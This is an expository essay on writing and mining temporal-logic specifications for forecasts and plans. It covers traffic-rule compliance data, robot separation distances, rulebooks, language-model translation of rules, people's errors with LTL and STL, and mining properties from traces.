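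| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Stay within the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not brake hard without reason | 94.93% |
| Do not pass on the right, with exceptions | 99.17% |
| Do not impede the traffic flow | 99.79% |
| Do not stop, reverse or make a U-turn; leave a lane for emergency vehicles | 100% |
| All of these rules together | 36.56% |

About 63% of vehicles broke at least one rule, and the shares that broke each rule add up to about 65%, so hardly any vehicle can have broken more than one. The violations are therefore spread across many drivers, and removing a few reckless ones from the data would not be enough.

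Some of the violations depend on how the researchers wrote the rules. Their speed rule includes an 80 km/h limit for lorries as well as the posted limits, so some of the 22% who broke it may be lorry drivers going slightly over 80 km/h. The way the rule was written is less likely to explain the safe-distance violations, because that formula was already lenient.

Esterle and colleagues measured the share of time in violation instead of the share of vehicles, using recordings of merging traffic and assuming a reaction time of 1 second. Drivers failed to keep a safe distance about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. About one in four lane changes left too little room for the vehicle behind. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) measured how far drivers fell short of a safe distance and reports an average shortfall of around 10%. The three measures can't be combined into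 one violation rate, but they all indicate that breaking this rule is ordinary behaviour.

A predictor that must keep every car at a safe distance would therefore be wrong about many of them. If a driver stays 7 m behind a lorry at 100 km/h, the constraint moves the forecast back to at least 10.2 m, which makes the predicted gap at least 3 m larger than the real one.

### A red light in a plan and in a forecast

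The rule "always, if the light is red, the car does not cross the stop line" is a sound constraint on a plan, like the duty to send a patrol car to the school. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model proposes driving decisions, and a separate program checks them against formalised traffic rules, such as keeping a safe distance.

If the same formula constrains a forecast of other drivers, it can cause a crash. Suppose an automated car approaches a junction on green while another car approaches from the side on red. The other car is 20 m from its stop line, travelling at a steady 15 m/s. It could still stop by braking at 5.6 m/s², but the driver is looking at a phone. An unconstrained forecaster extends the car's motion and predicts that it will cross the line in 1.3 seconds. The constrained forecaster predicts that it will stop at the line, so the automated car continues into its path. The constraint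 could still improve average accuracy, because most drivers do stop at red lights.

If the car is only 10 m from the line, stopping in time would require a deceleration of 11.25 m/s², but tyres can supply only about 7.8 m/s² on the dry road in the previous section. No forecast can then satisfy both the law and physics, so the predictor must allow one that breaks the law.

German courts have stated a rule that could lead to this mistake. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 20 rules from court decisions used to test language models. Under the rule, if a solid white line separates the lanes of a road, a pedestrian who crosses "may trust" that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane. This is a sensible way to assign blame after an accident, but it is not evidence about whether a vehicle is coming.

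A rule can be unsafe to use in forecasts even if practically everyone obeys it. None of the vehicles in the motorway recordings reversed or made a U-turn, so ruling out both would have caused no forecasting errors there. But the recordings last seconds and cover only a few stretches of road, and the same forecaster would be useless if it met a driver going the wrong way.

It is better to use the red-light rule as a monitor, so that the automated car brakes when another driver is forecast to break it. This helps the software find dangerous drivers, whereas forcing forecasts to obey the rule would hide them. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff mention earlier work that trained neural networks to predict other drivers' violations, and suggest using those predictions in forecasts of the drivers' movement.

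### How far a robot should stay from a person

One way to keep people safe when they share a workspace with robots is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows down or stops before a person comes too close. The minimum distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. ISO moved most of that specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2:2025, which covers speed and separation monitoring in clause 5.14.5 and the distance in a mandatory annex.

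Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, give the formula from the specification as

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_h is the distance the person covers before the robot has stopped, S_r is the distance the robot covers before it reacts, and S_s is its stopping distance. C allows for a hand or arm that enters the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

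Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, braking evenly, and the last three terms total 0.2 m. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives a simplified formula for such cases, which works out as follows:

- the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m
- the robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m before it reacts
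- the robot covers 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 m while braking, because its average speed is half its initial speed
- the margins add 0.20 m.

The total is 1.09 m. If the person runs at 3 m/s, the first term becomes 1.20 m and the total becomes 1.65 m.

The formula therefore contains a forecast of human behaviour. According to Bricher and Müller, when no sensor measures a person's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 m/s at distances above 0.5 m and 2.0 m/s below that. A robot that assumes 1.6 m/s begins to stop when the person is 1.09 m away. If the person is running at 3 m/s, they meet about 0.29 seconds later, while the robot is still moving at about 0.4 m/s.

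The assumption is more reasonable in a factory than in a hospital corridor or a shop. According to ISO's introduction, the standard applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. The people allowed near the robot there are working adults, and a factory can tell its staff not to run. In a hospital corridor or a shop, a child may run towards the robot, and the formula then gives too small a distance.

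An engineer could assume 3 m/s everywhere, but the robot would then slow down more often and do less work, and the factory might disable the monitor as a result. Another option is to measure people more closely. Bricher and Müller used a depth camera and neural networks to locate people's body parts and adjusted the robot's speed accordingly, which shortened its work cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They stress that the system is not certified, and they tested it on only a few people and tasks.

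### Vague terms, exceptions and borders

Maierhofer and colleagues explain that traffic rules are usually imprecise because courts must be able to judge cases with little evidence. An automated car has to apply the rules before any court interprets them, so someone has to choose exact numbers. German law allows drivers to overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle. A court set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h, and Esterle and colleagues applied it to cars because they had no other figure. They found no value that an automated car could use for "dense traffic", in which drivers may pass on the right, so they chose eight or more vehicles within 20 m.

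Omitting exceptions is another source of error. German drivers may also pass on the right in acceleration lanes, in lanes that branch off from the main road, and on multi-lane roads in towns. A formula without these exceptions would reject lawful plans. The red-light rule above has the same defect, because drivers at German junctions with a green arrow sign may turn right on red after stopping. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff include the arrow but leave out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers, who can wave a car through a red light.

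Programmers sometimes add their own exceptions to a rule. Nour and Zaki (2021), in *Towards Formalization and Monitoring of Microscopic Traffic Parameters Using Temporal Logic*, wrote an STL formula for speed limits that tolerates a car above the limit if it slows down again within a set time. The exception is useful in a traffic monitor, which would otherwise report every brief lapse, but in a constraint on a car's plans it would permit repeated speeding.

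Traffic rules also differ between countries. Some German motorways have no speed limit, and the rule against passing on the right becomes a rule against passing on the left in Britain. German law also requires a "zipper merge" when a lane ends, in which each driver in the continuing lane lets in one car. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, on which many national traffic laws are based, doesn't contain this rule. Formulas that are reliable in Munich may therefore be wrong in another country whose law follows the same treaty.

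### Conflicts between rules

The zipper merge also conflicts with another German rule, which gives traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway the right of way. Esterle and colleagues point out that the law doesn't make the zipper merge an exception to this rule. When two drivers collide during such a merge, courts often divide the blame between them. A consistency check can find such a contradiction in a set of formulas, but it can't determine which rule should take precedence.

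In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, propose ranking the rules. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome complies and is larger for worse violations. A speed rule, for example, might multiply the time spent above the limit by the largest excess. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority, which can leave some pairs unranked.

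Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that y violates more. Suppose a car is about to hit an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double white line. Swerving is better because the rule against collisions ranks higher than the rule against crossing the line. No outcome is forbidden outright, so the car still has a best option when every option breaks some rule.

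Censi and colleagues describe a rulebook that gives avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault priority over avoiding collisions that others cause. If swerving around an obstacle in its lane would cause a collision with an oncoming car, the car therefore hits the obstacle. A manufacturer concerned about liability would probably favour this ranking, but a passenger might prefer one based on expected injuries. Censi and colleagues write that the priorities should ideally come from national regulations based on public debate, with developers settling whatever the regulations leave open.

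A strict ranking of rules can also be too rigid, because the smallest improvement on a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. For example, if keeping one metre from parked cars ranks above staying in the lane, a car that is 99 centimetres away should cross the line to gain the last centimetre. Engineers can reduce this problem by choosing thresholds carefully, but they again have to choose numbers that aren't in the law.

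Rulebooks handle regional differences by starting from a shared base and adding local rules or priorities. Censi and colleagues prove that a new rule preserves the existing preferences if it ranks below all the others. A local safety rule may need to rank near the top, where it can reverse earlier choices, so developers would have to retest the car's behaviour.

Ranking rules solves a planning problem. A rulebook orders outcomes by how desirable they are, which does not show how likely they are. Using one to predict other drivers' behaviour assumes that they share its priorities and act on them.

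### Translating the rules with language models

Experts have written most formalised traffic rules by hand, which is slow and expensive. Language models can produce a first draft. An early system, TR2MTL (2024), used GPT-4 to translate rules from German law and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review, reports that TR2MTL reached an accuracy of 72.91%.

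Zin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 by having it translate their 20 court-derived rules, all about the solid white line, into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. Their method uses one long instruction telling the model to work in four stages. The model first identifies who may or may not do what and under which conditions, then describes the road scene that the rule presupposes, maps both to logical terms, and writes the program. For comparison, they gave the model 19 worked examples without the stages, once with rules in ordinary English and once with rules in simplified, more regular English.

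| Method | Correct translations out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Four stages, ordinary English | 15 (75%) |
| Worked examples, ordinary English | 12 (60%) |
| Worked examples, simplified English | 11 (55%) |

The sample is too small to establish that the stages help. On ordinary English, the two methods differed on only five rules, of which the four-stage method got four right and the worked examples got one. A score of 15 out of 20 is also compatible with a true accuracy of about 51% to 91%. GPT-4.1 is several generations old, so current models may well do better.

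Even 75% is low for this purpose, because a planner uses many rules at once. If each translation had an independent 75% chance of being correct, all ten translations in a set would be correct only about 6% of the time. The errors can also be hard to spot. In one case, a lane was for traffic going straight on or turning left, and the model given worked examples in ordinary English wrote "and" instead of "or". The result looks like a normal formula but applies to the wrong lanes.

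Zin and colleagues found three more general weaknesses. The model tended to turn instructions such as "stop until the light turns green" into permanent prohibitions, partly because Prolog has no built-in operators for time. It translated many exceptions correctly but did not consistently specify which of two conflicting rules takes priority. It also often turned vague phrases into terms such as "safe_distance" without giving a distance in metres. A target language with time operators would help with the first weakness, and a rulebook with the second. Better models alone won't fix the third, because the statute doesn't contain the number and someone has to choose it.

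## The case for specifications written by users

Suppose a city will hold its first marathon next Sunday and close a bridge from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. In past years, about 900 vehicles an hour crossed the bridge on Sunday mornings, so a predictor trained on those records will forecast roughly 900. Neither physics nor traffic law gives any reason to expect fewer. The official who arranged the closure can correct the forecast with the one-line specification always[8,14](flow < 1).

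Operators often know about plans, new equipment and new limits before any of these affect the data. They also remember rare events that barely appear in it. People affected by a system's decisions have similar knowledge. For example, a head teacher may know that children cross a side road at quarter past three, although it has no marked crossing. This matters when a program times the traffic signals there.

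Users are also the only people who can confirm that a specification requires the right thing. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its stated requirements, from validation, which checks that the requirements match what people need. Computers can do much of the verification, but validation depends on people. The paper cites the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who wrote that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than mistakes in implementing them.

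If Leveson is right, the greatest danger is that a program perfectly enforces a wrong formula. The case for having users write specifications therefore depends on whether they can turn what they know into a correct formula.

### Writing STL, filling in templates and structured English

The direct route is to write STL by hand. He, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *DeepSTL*, give a requirement that appears to concern a motor. Whenever its voltage drops to zero, its speed must reach zero within 100 time units and stay there for at least 20. The formula is

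always(rise(voltage = 0) → eventually[0,100] always[0,20](speed = 0)).

"Rise" marks the moment when the condition becomes true. "Eventually" allows up to 100 units to pass after that moment, and "always" then requires 20 units at zero. If an engineer swaps the last two operators, the formula still looks reasonable, but a motor that stops for a single instant after 50 units satisfies it, because at every point in the first 20 units, that instant lies within the next 100.

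Templates avoid much of this trouble, because the user chooses a ready-made form and fills in the quantities and numbers. Jie He and colleagues sorted 130 specifications from scientific papers and industrial documents into four groups. The traffic examples in the table are illustrations.

| Template | Typical form | Traffic example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance or reachability | always(p), eventually(p) | The flow stays below 1,800 | 30.0% |
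| Immediate response | always(p → q) | Whenever the bridge is closed, its flow is below 1 | 20.8% |
| Temporal response | always(p → eventually q) | Within 30 minutes of an accident being cleared, speeds exceed 40 km/h | 25.4% |
| Stabilisation or recurrence | eventually always(p), always eventually(p) | A bus comes at least every 15 minutes | 23.8% |

Nineteen of the 130 specifications had a more complicated structure than their group's usual form, so a short menu of templates would cover about 85% of this sample. Published specifications may be tidier than what a plant operator wants to write. Operators using templates must also still choose between "eventually" and "always", which is where many mistakes happen.

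A third route is structured English, in which the user writes sentences in a restricted grammar and fixed rules convert them to formulas. "Whenever the pump stops, eventually the valve will close" is easy enough to read, but the sentences become awkward when a formula doesn't fit a common pattern. In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) describe a teaching program they built that uses fixed rules to turn formulas into English. They admit that some of its output is confusing, such as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds".

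### Translation from ordinary English

Most operators would rather type a sentence and let software write the formula. DeepSTL, a neural translator, is an attempt by He and colleagues to do this for STL. They couldn't find enough real requirements paired with formulas to train it, so they wrote a grammar that generates random formulas with several possible English versions of each. They report high translation quality for patterns well covered in training, which is a narrower achievement than translating whatever an operator might type.

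Later translators use large language models. Several recent ones produce linear temporal logic (LTL), an older, related logic in which statements are either true or false and time passes in steps. A translator into STL can make more kinds of errors because it must also identify thresholds and time limits.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested six language models on 15 requirements, with five attempts at each. On average, about 75% of attempts were correct, the same rate Zin and colleagues found for their four-stage translation of court rules. The success rate varied widely between requirements, from 100% on two of them to 17% on the hardest.

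Repeated attempts helped with most requirements but not the hardest, on which four of the six models failed all five times. Across all 15 requirements, at least one of a model's five formulas was correct in about 91% of cases. An operator benefits only if they can recognise which formula is correct.

Smaller models can also translate requirements into LTL with help from other software, which would suit a plant that wants to keep its documents on its own computers. *LTLGuard* (2026) tested four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Adding software that restricts the output to valid formulas and supplies relevant examples improved all four, especially those that were weakest at LTL. The paper also lists ambiguous requirements for which the model's formula differed from the expected one. A better model can't settle what the writer of such a requirement intended, just as it can't for a vague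 statute.

The usual tests of translators are also easier than the task in a control room. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), for instance, counts a translation as correct if it is logically equivalent to a reference formula, and each test sentence comes with definitions of its terms. An operator has no reference formula and would have to define terms such as "around the school", which may be the hardest part of the work.

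### Errors in a published table

The examples in *STLnet* show how easily a formula can depart from its sentence, even when researchers write both. The rule for the shopping mall is meant to limit rises and falls alike to 1,000 people in ten minutes, but Ma and colleagues write it as

exits < 5 → always[0,10](Δx < 1000).

A fall of 5,000 passes with a margin of 1,000 − (−5,000) = 6,000, compared with 1,000 when nobody enters or leaves. A rush for the exits therefore scores as safer than no movement at all.

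Reading Δx as the absolute change would fix this row but break the row about a concert, which uses Δx > 200 to express an increase of at least 200. Under that reading, 300 people leaving the mall would satisfy the concert row.

The interval is another problem. If Δx is the change from one minute to the next, the mall could gain 900 people every minute and pass, although it would gain 9,000 in ten minutes. And unless a program repeats the check throughout the day, the formula covers only the first ten minutes. A repaired version is

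always(exits < 5 → −1000 ≤ Δx ≤ 1000),

where Δx is the number of people now minus the number ten minutes ago. The fall of 5,000 now has a margin of −4,000.

The row about two intersections has the opposite fault and excludes correct forecasts. According to the sentence, if 10 cars pass intersection A, at least 10 should pass intersection B within five minutes. The formula is x₁ > 10 → eventually[0,5](x₂ > 10), which requires nothing when exactly 10 cars pass A. Suppose each reading counts the cars in one minute, and 12 cars pass A and reach B at two or three a minute. Then x₂ never exceeds 10, so the formula rejects a forecast in which every car arrives. Adding up the readings at B over the five minutes and requiring a total of at least 10 would fix this.

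The patrol car requirement needs a different kind of repair. "At least 1 patrol car around school every day" becomes eventually[0,24](cars ≥ 1), which is satisfied by a car that drives past once at 3 a.m. If the formula is checked every midnight, it also allows a 46-hour gap between visits, from 1 a.m. on Monday to 11 p.m. on Tuesday.

The formula here is a fair translation of a vague sentence, so someone has to ask the school what it wants. If it wants a car there throughout the school day, the formula should be always[8,16](cars ≥ 1). If it wants a car to arrive between 8:00 and 8:30 and stay for half an hour, the formula should be eventually[8,8.5] always[0,0.5](cars ≥ 1).

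### How often people misread and miswrite formulas

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022) describes a research talk about planning robots' movements with LTL. The speaker's introduction to the logic contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew LTL, noticed it. The incident led Greenman and colleagues to test students and researchers over two years. The tasks included explaining a formula in English and writing a formula for an English sentence. Most of the questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

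In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later ran similar tests on new groups. Three of the groups worked with a version of LTL for finite traces, which is a closer fit for forecasts.

| Group | Wrong when explaining formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
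| 11 logic students thinking aloud, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| 31 embedded-systems students before a lecture on LTL, 2022 | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students on the same course after the lecture, 2022 | 39% | 63% |
| 22 students, finite traces, 2023 | 16% | 21% |
| 24 respondents from a research symposium and its attendees' groups, finite traces, 2023 | 20% | 34% |
| 18 students, finite traces, 2024 | 16% | 25% |

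The groups answered different questions, so the rows are hard to compare. But within every row, writing was harder than reading, and users who supply specifications have to write them.

These figures probably overstate the errors in everyday specifications. For the first study's later rounds, the researchers chose questions that had already led to many mistakes, and participants had no software to check what their formulas meant. Some answers counted as errors were reasonable readings of unclear English, including 18 from the students in 2021. On the other hand, real specifications are usually longer than these one-sentence exercises.

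The most common writing error in the first study was leaving out "always". Without it, "if the flow exceeds 1,500, the queue clears within an hour" applies only to the first reading. Four of the researchers made a subtler mistake with sentences such as "the red light is on in exactly one state". They wrote that the light is on at some point and then stays off for ever. A light that flashes five times before going off for good satisfies that formula, because its last flash meets the condition. If a water company used the same kind of formula to limit a pump to one start a day, the formula would also allow several starts.

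It isn't clear how much training helps. The embedded-systems students' error rate fell only from 66% to 63% after their lecture, although the second set of questions was harder. Prasad and colleagues' tutor gives learners exercises aimed at their own misconceptions and shows an example trace when they make a mistake. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 of its questions and got 23% wrong, most often because they misunderstood "always". Prasad and colleagues don't report whether users improved with practice.

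### Judging whether a specification is safe

An operator who lets software write the formulas still has to approve them. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, could check STL specifications. The participants saw a small map for a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether the blue team would always win if it followed the specification, could follow it and still lose, or could not follow it at all.

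Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. Random guessing among the three answers would score about 33%, but always answering "valid" would score about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants usually recognised valid specifications, but more often than not they also accepted those that allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop checking once they find one winning plan. Participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Most participants preferred specifications in English to raw formulas or decision trees, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

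Hurley and colleagues tried to fix this by making people work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications for a similar game, choosing between two answers each time. One group had to draw paths that satisfied the specification before answering. A second group did the same and also got feedback on whether its paths satisfied the specification. A control group answered without drawing paths or getting feedback.

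The groups scored 66%, 67% and 62%, and the differences weren't significant. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent. The overall score of 65% isn't evidence of progress over the earlier study, because guessing between two answers gives 50%.

Participants who wrongly approved an unsafe specification were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They had understood the constraints well enough to follow them but hadn't found a path that followed them and still lost. One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

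Both experiments used an abstract game in a single session, and many participants were new to formal logic. A nurse judging a rule for her own ward, or an operator judging one for a familiar pump, might think of dangerous cases more easily, but neither experiment tested this. The results are still a strong reason not to treat a user's approval as proof that a formula is safe.

### What automatic checks and examples can catch

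A consistency check can find some mistakes in a specification without human judgement. For example, it will find the conflict if residents demand fewer than 300 lorries an hour on a road at night and a depot requires at least 400. Ma and colleagues' algorithm runs such a check before training. It works out which ranges of values would satisfy the specification at each hour, and stops if no combination works.

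A program can also check whether a formula is trivially true by searching for a trace that satisfies its negation. If there is none, no trace can violate the formula. A related check looks for conditions that never occur. The mall rule applies only when there are fewer than five exits, so in a mall that always has six, every forecast passes. An operator might wrongly conclude from this perfect record that the rule is working.

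Neither check detects the errors in *STLnet*'s table. In a mall with four exits, a rise of 500 satisfies the printed formula and a rise of 2,000 violates it, so the formula is neither contradictory nor trivial. The patrol formula also passes both checks, because a day with one car satisfies it and a day with no cars violates it.

Example traces can do better if software chooses them well. Hurley and colleagues suggest automatically showing people traces that barely satisfy a formula. This would work for the patrol car, because a single visit at three in the morning barely satisfies the formula and the head teacher would object to it. It could easily fail for the mall, because traces near the limit contain rises of just under 1,000, which the manager would accept, whereas the fall of 5,000 is far from the limit. The software would also need to show some traces that satisfy the formula by a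 large margin.

A specification tool could also borrow the tutor's method of creating wrong answers, which alters a correct formula according to known misconceptions, for example by deleting an "always" or replacing it with "eventually". The tool would alter the user's formula in the same way, then find a day that satisfies one version but not the other. For the patrol car, it could show a day with one brief visit and a day with a car present throughout school hours, and ask which would be acceptable. Siu and colleagues similarly propose letting people choose among several specifications, to counter the tendency to approve whatever they see. The tutor's existing rules change logical operators but not numerical limits, so they wouldn't add the mall's missing lower bound.

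An earlier translator, nl2spec, lets users correct its output interactively. A similar tool could show the mall manager a fall of 5,000, record the manager's objection and add the lower bound. It should then show new examples, since a repair can introduce a new mistake. This works only if the manager recognises a bad example.

### A clear formula for a mistaken belief

The property about concerts shows what happens when the user is wrong about the world. Suppose the mall's manager believes that every Friday concert brings at least 200 extra visitors within two hours. Careful engineers write

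concert on Friday → eventually[0,2](Δx ≥ 200),

and define Δx as the increase since the concert ended. The manager understands the formula perfectly. Shown an example with 250 extra visitors, the manager accepts it, and shown one with 50, the manager rejects it as unrealistic. The formula is consistent and isn't trivial.

The next concert is for young children, whose parents take them straight home, and only 50 people come to the mall. A predictor that enforces the property still forecasts at least 200, so the shops bring in staff they don't need. If the manager had believed that no concert could bring more than 200, the same kind of mistake could leave the mall without enough security guards.

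The manager's experience may have been real. Suppose one concert in ten brings fewer than 200 people. The chance that ten concerts in a row bring at least 200 is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a manager could easily see ten confirmations of a false rule. Testing the formula in a simulator won't help if the engineers built the simulator from the same belief. Greenman and colleagues make this point about LTL in their first study, where they note that no counterexample will reveal a mistake shared by a system and its formula.

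If the manager recorded how many concerts the figure came from and what kind of audience they had, the engineers could limit the rule to similar concerts or use it only to raise an alarm. Door counts from later concerts can reveal the mistake if someone keeps comparing them with the formula.

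## The case for properties mined from recorded behaviour

The concert rule could have come from the mall's door counts instead of the manager's memory. Suppose the mall kept counts from 40 Friday concerts and the smallest increase was 50 people. A program can find that figure quickly. Mining means using a computer to extract properties like this one from recorded behaviour.

Mining is most useful where nobody has a good requirement to write down. *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2013) cites requirements such as "resistance to turbulence" and "signal should eventually settle", which no program can check as they stand. It adds that old control code is often hard for anyone but its original developers to understand. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic, 2020) notes that designers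 seldom express a component's assumptions about its inputs in a machine-checkable form.

Written requirements also go out of date. If a water plant's manual lists 0.5 m as the tank level at which a pump starts, but the operators raised the setting to 0.8 m two years ago, only the recent records contain the right number. Records can also contain relations that nobody thought to state. A plant with 50 sensors has 1,225 sensor pairs, far more than an engineer would examine one by one. Two distant pipes might lose pressure together because they share a supply that everyone has forgotten.

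Mined properties also suit forecasts because they describe actual behaviour. Many drivers in the German motorway recordings broke the safe-distance rule, so the smallest recorded gap is a much better guide than the rule to what drivers do. The same gap would be a very poor limit for a program that plans a car's own movements.

### Template mining

Jin and colleagues' method needs a simulation of the system and a template whose numbers are still blank, such as π in always(speed < π). Engineers can take templates from standard measures of control quality, such as how long a signal takes to settle, or from an analysis of the system's hazards. After at least one ordinary simulation, the program repeats three steps:

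1. **Fit the numbers.** The program finds the tightest values for which the formula holds on every trace so far. If the highest speed so far is 90 mph, π is just above 90.
2. **Search for a counterexample.** An optimiser varies the inputs, such as the throttle and the brake, and looks for the simulation with the lowest robustness. If that is below zero, it has found a counterexample.
3. **Add the counterexample to the traces** and fit the numbers again. The program stops when the search finds no counterexample.

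Fitting is fast for many templates because they are monotonic. If a car never exceeds 100 mph, it never exceeds 101 mph either, so the program can halve the range of possible values with each check. Finding π between 0 and 200 mph to within 0.1 mph takes 11 checks, whereas trying every value could take 2,000. With two blanks of this size, halving takes 22 checks, whereas trying every combination could take 4 million.

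A template with two blanks, such as "from time τ on, the error stays below π", can have more than one tightest fit, because allowing a larger error π permits an earlier time τ. *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) fitted the two values in both orders on a model of a petrol engine's fuel control. Fitting π first gave an error band two-thirds as wide as fitting τ first, but the signal took 13% longer to settle into it. Both results describe the engine correctly, so the engineer has to decide whether a narrower band or faster settling matters more.

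On a simulated car with a four-speed automatic gearbox, the method found a top speed of 155.5 mph and a maximum engine speed of 4,857 revolutions a minute. Jin and colleagues could confirm these values, because the car reaches both at full throttle. They had more trouble with the template "after a shift into second gear, the car stays in second for at least τ seconds". They ran the search with different numbers of random starting points:

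| Starting points | Simulations | Mined minimum time in second gear |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 | 1.05 s |
| 100 | 243 | 0.137 s |
| 1,000 | 1,246 | 0.059 s |

An engineer who stopped at the first row would have accepted a minimum about 18 times too long, and a predictor that enforced it would have excluded shifts that the gearbox makes. The search is difficult here because gears are whole numbers, so a small change in the throttle usually leaves the robustness unchanged and gives the optimiser no direction to follow. The last row may not be the true minimum either, since no method can find every counterexample in systems of this general kind. Jin and colleagues argue that a property which survives an extensive search is still likely to be close to the real one, but the table supports this only if the search really is extensive.

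Jin and colleagues got the method's best result when they used it to find a bug in an industrial model of a diesel engine's air supply. The model had more than 4,000 components. They mined the settling time of the error, which is the difference between the actual and intended pressure in the intake. The designers wanted the error to settle to within 10% of the signal's amplitude as early as possible. After four rounds, the fitted settling time was close to the end of the simulation and the error was still too large, because the search had found inputs that made the pressure oscillate without settling.

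The designers confirmed that this was a real bug, and the team traced it to a wrong value in a lookup table. About 100,000 simulations of a revised model produced no such oscillation. Ordinary testing would have required someone to suspect the oscillation and describe it beforehand, including its size and starting time.

### Why good traces alone cannot fix a property

Many operators have years of records of normal operation but no simulation in which they can test extreme conditions. Suppose the highest flow in a road's records is 1,740 vehicles an hour. The formula always(flow ≤ π) fits those records whether π is 1,740, 1,800 or a million. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025), a survey of mining linear temporal logic formulas, calls learning from good examples alone "inherently ill-posed". The shortest formula that fits any set of good traces is "true",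 which every possible trace satisfies.

Choosing the formula with the highest robustness makes this worse, because the loosest limit has the largest margin. Miners therefore look for tight formulas. Jin and colleagues call a value δ-tight if the formula fits the traces but would fail if the value moved by at most δ. With a δ of 10, π can be anything from 1,740 to just under 1,750. Neider and Roy describe a similar idea for whole formulas, which is to choose one that fits the traces and is below a certain length, where no stricter formula also meets both conditions. *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues, 2025) cites TeLEx, a 2019 tool that also uses a measure of tightness to learn STL formulas from good traces.

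A tight limit can exclude normal behaviour that the records don't contain. If next year's busiest holiday brings 1,790 vehicles an hour, the limit of 1,740 will exclude a normal day. Mohammadinejad and colleagues warn that tight values mined from good traces may not generalise beyond those traces. An engineer can add a margin of 5%, which raises the limit to 1,827, but nothing in the records justifies choosing 5% over 2%.

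Bad traces would help narrow the range for π. If a known sensor fault once produced a reading of 1,900, then π must be at least 1,740 and less than 1,900. That range is still wide, but it excludes a value such as one million.

### Mining from labelled traces

When someone has labelled recorded traces as good or bad, a miner can search for a formula that the good traces satisfy and the bad ones violate. Saveri and Bortolussi (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data*, do this with a fixed set of recordings and no model of the system. They score a formula by the difference between its average robustness on good and on bad traces, divided by the sum of the two standard deviations, so a higher score means a clearer separation. If a formula's robustness averages 3 on good runs of a pump, with a standard deviation of 1, and −2 on bad runs, with a standard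 deviation of 1.5, the score is 5/2.5 = 2.

Labelling traces as good or bad doesn't remove the risk of fitting them too closely. As Neider and Roy explain, a program could list the first difference between each good trace and each bad one and join these differences into one very long formula. The formula would separate the examples perfectly but capture nothing general about the system. Mining methods therefore favour short formulas or limit their length.

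Nesterini and colleagues used labels to get around a practical problem. A safety rule often concerns something that the machine can't measure directly, such as the true distance to another car, which a simulator knows exactly but a camera only suggests. They wanted a formula about the camera's measurements that gives warning before the distance rule fails. Their method has four steps:

1. Simulate many drives, recording both the true distance and the camera's measurements.
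2. Label a drive unsafe if it breaks the distance rule at any point.
3. Delete the last 100 simulation steps from the camera record, so that the formula has to work from earlier evidence.
4. Search for short formulas about the camera record that separate safe from unsafe drives.

The search begins with a random formula, fits its numbers and then repeatedly replaces parts of it. It always accepts changes that improve the formula. Early on, it also accepts many that make it worse, which lets it escape dead ends, but it accepts fewer of these as it goes on.

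Unsafe drives were rare, so a formula that classified every drive as safe would have looked accurate. The researchers therefore scored errors on safe and unsafe drives separately, with lower scores being better, and added a penalty of 2 if a formula misclassified more than 70% of either group. A formula that misses every unsafe drive scores above 3, while one that misclassifies a fifth of each group scores about 0.4 plus a small term for the size of its errors. The final monitor sums the robustness of ten mined formulas and raises an alarm if the total is negative.

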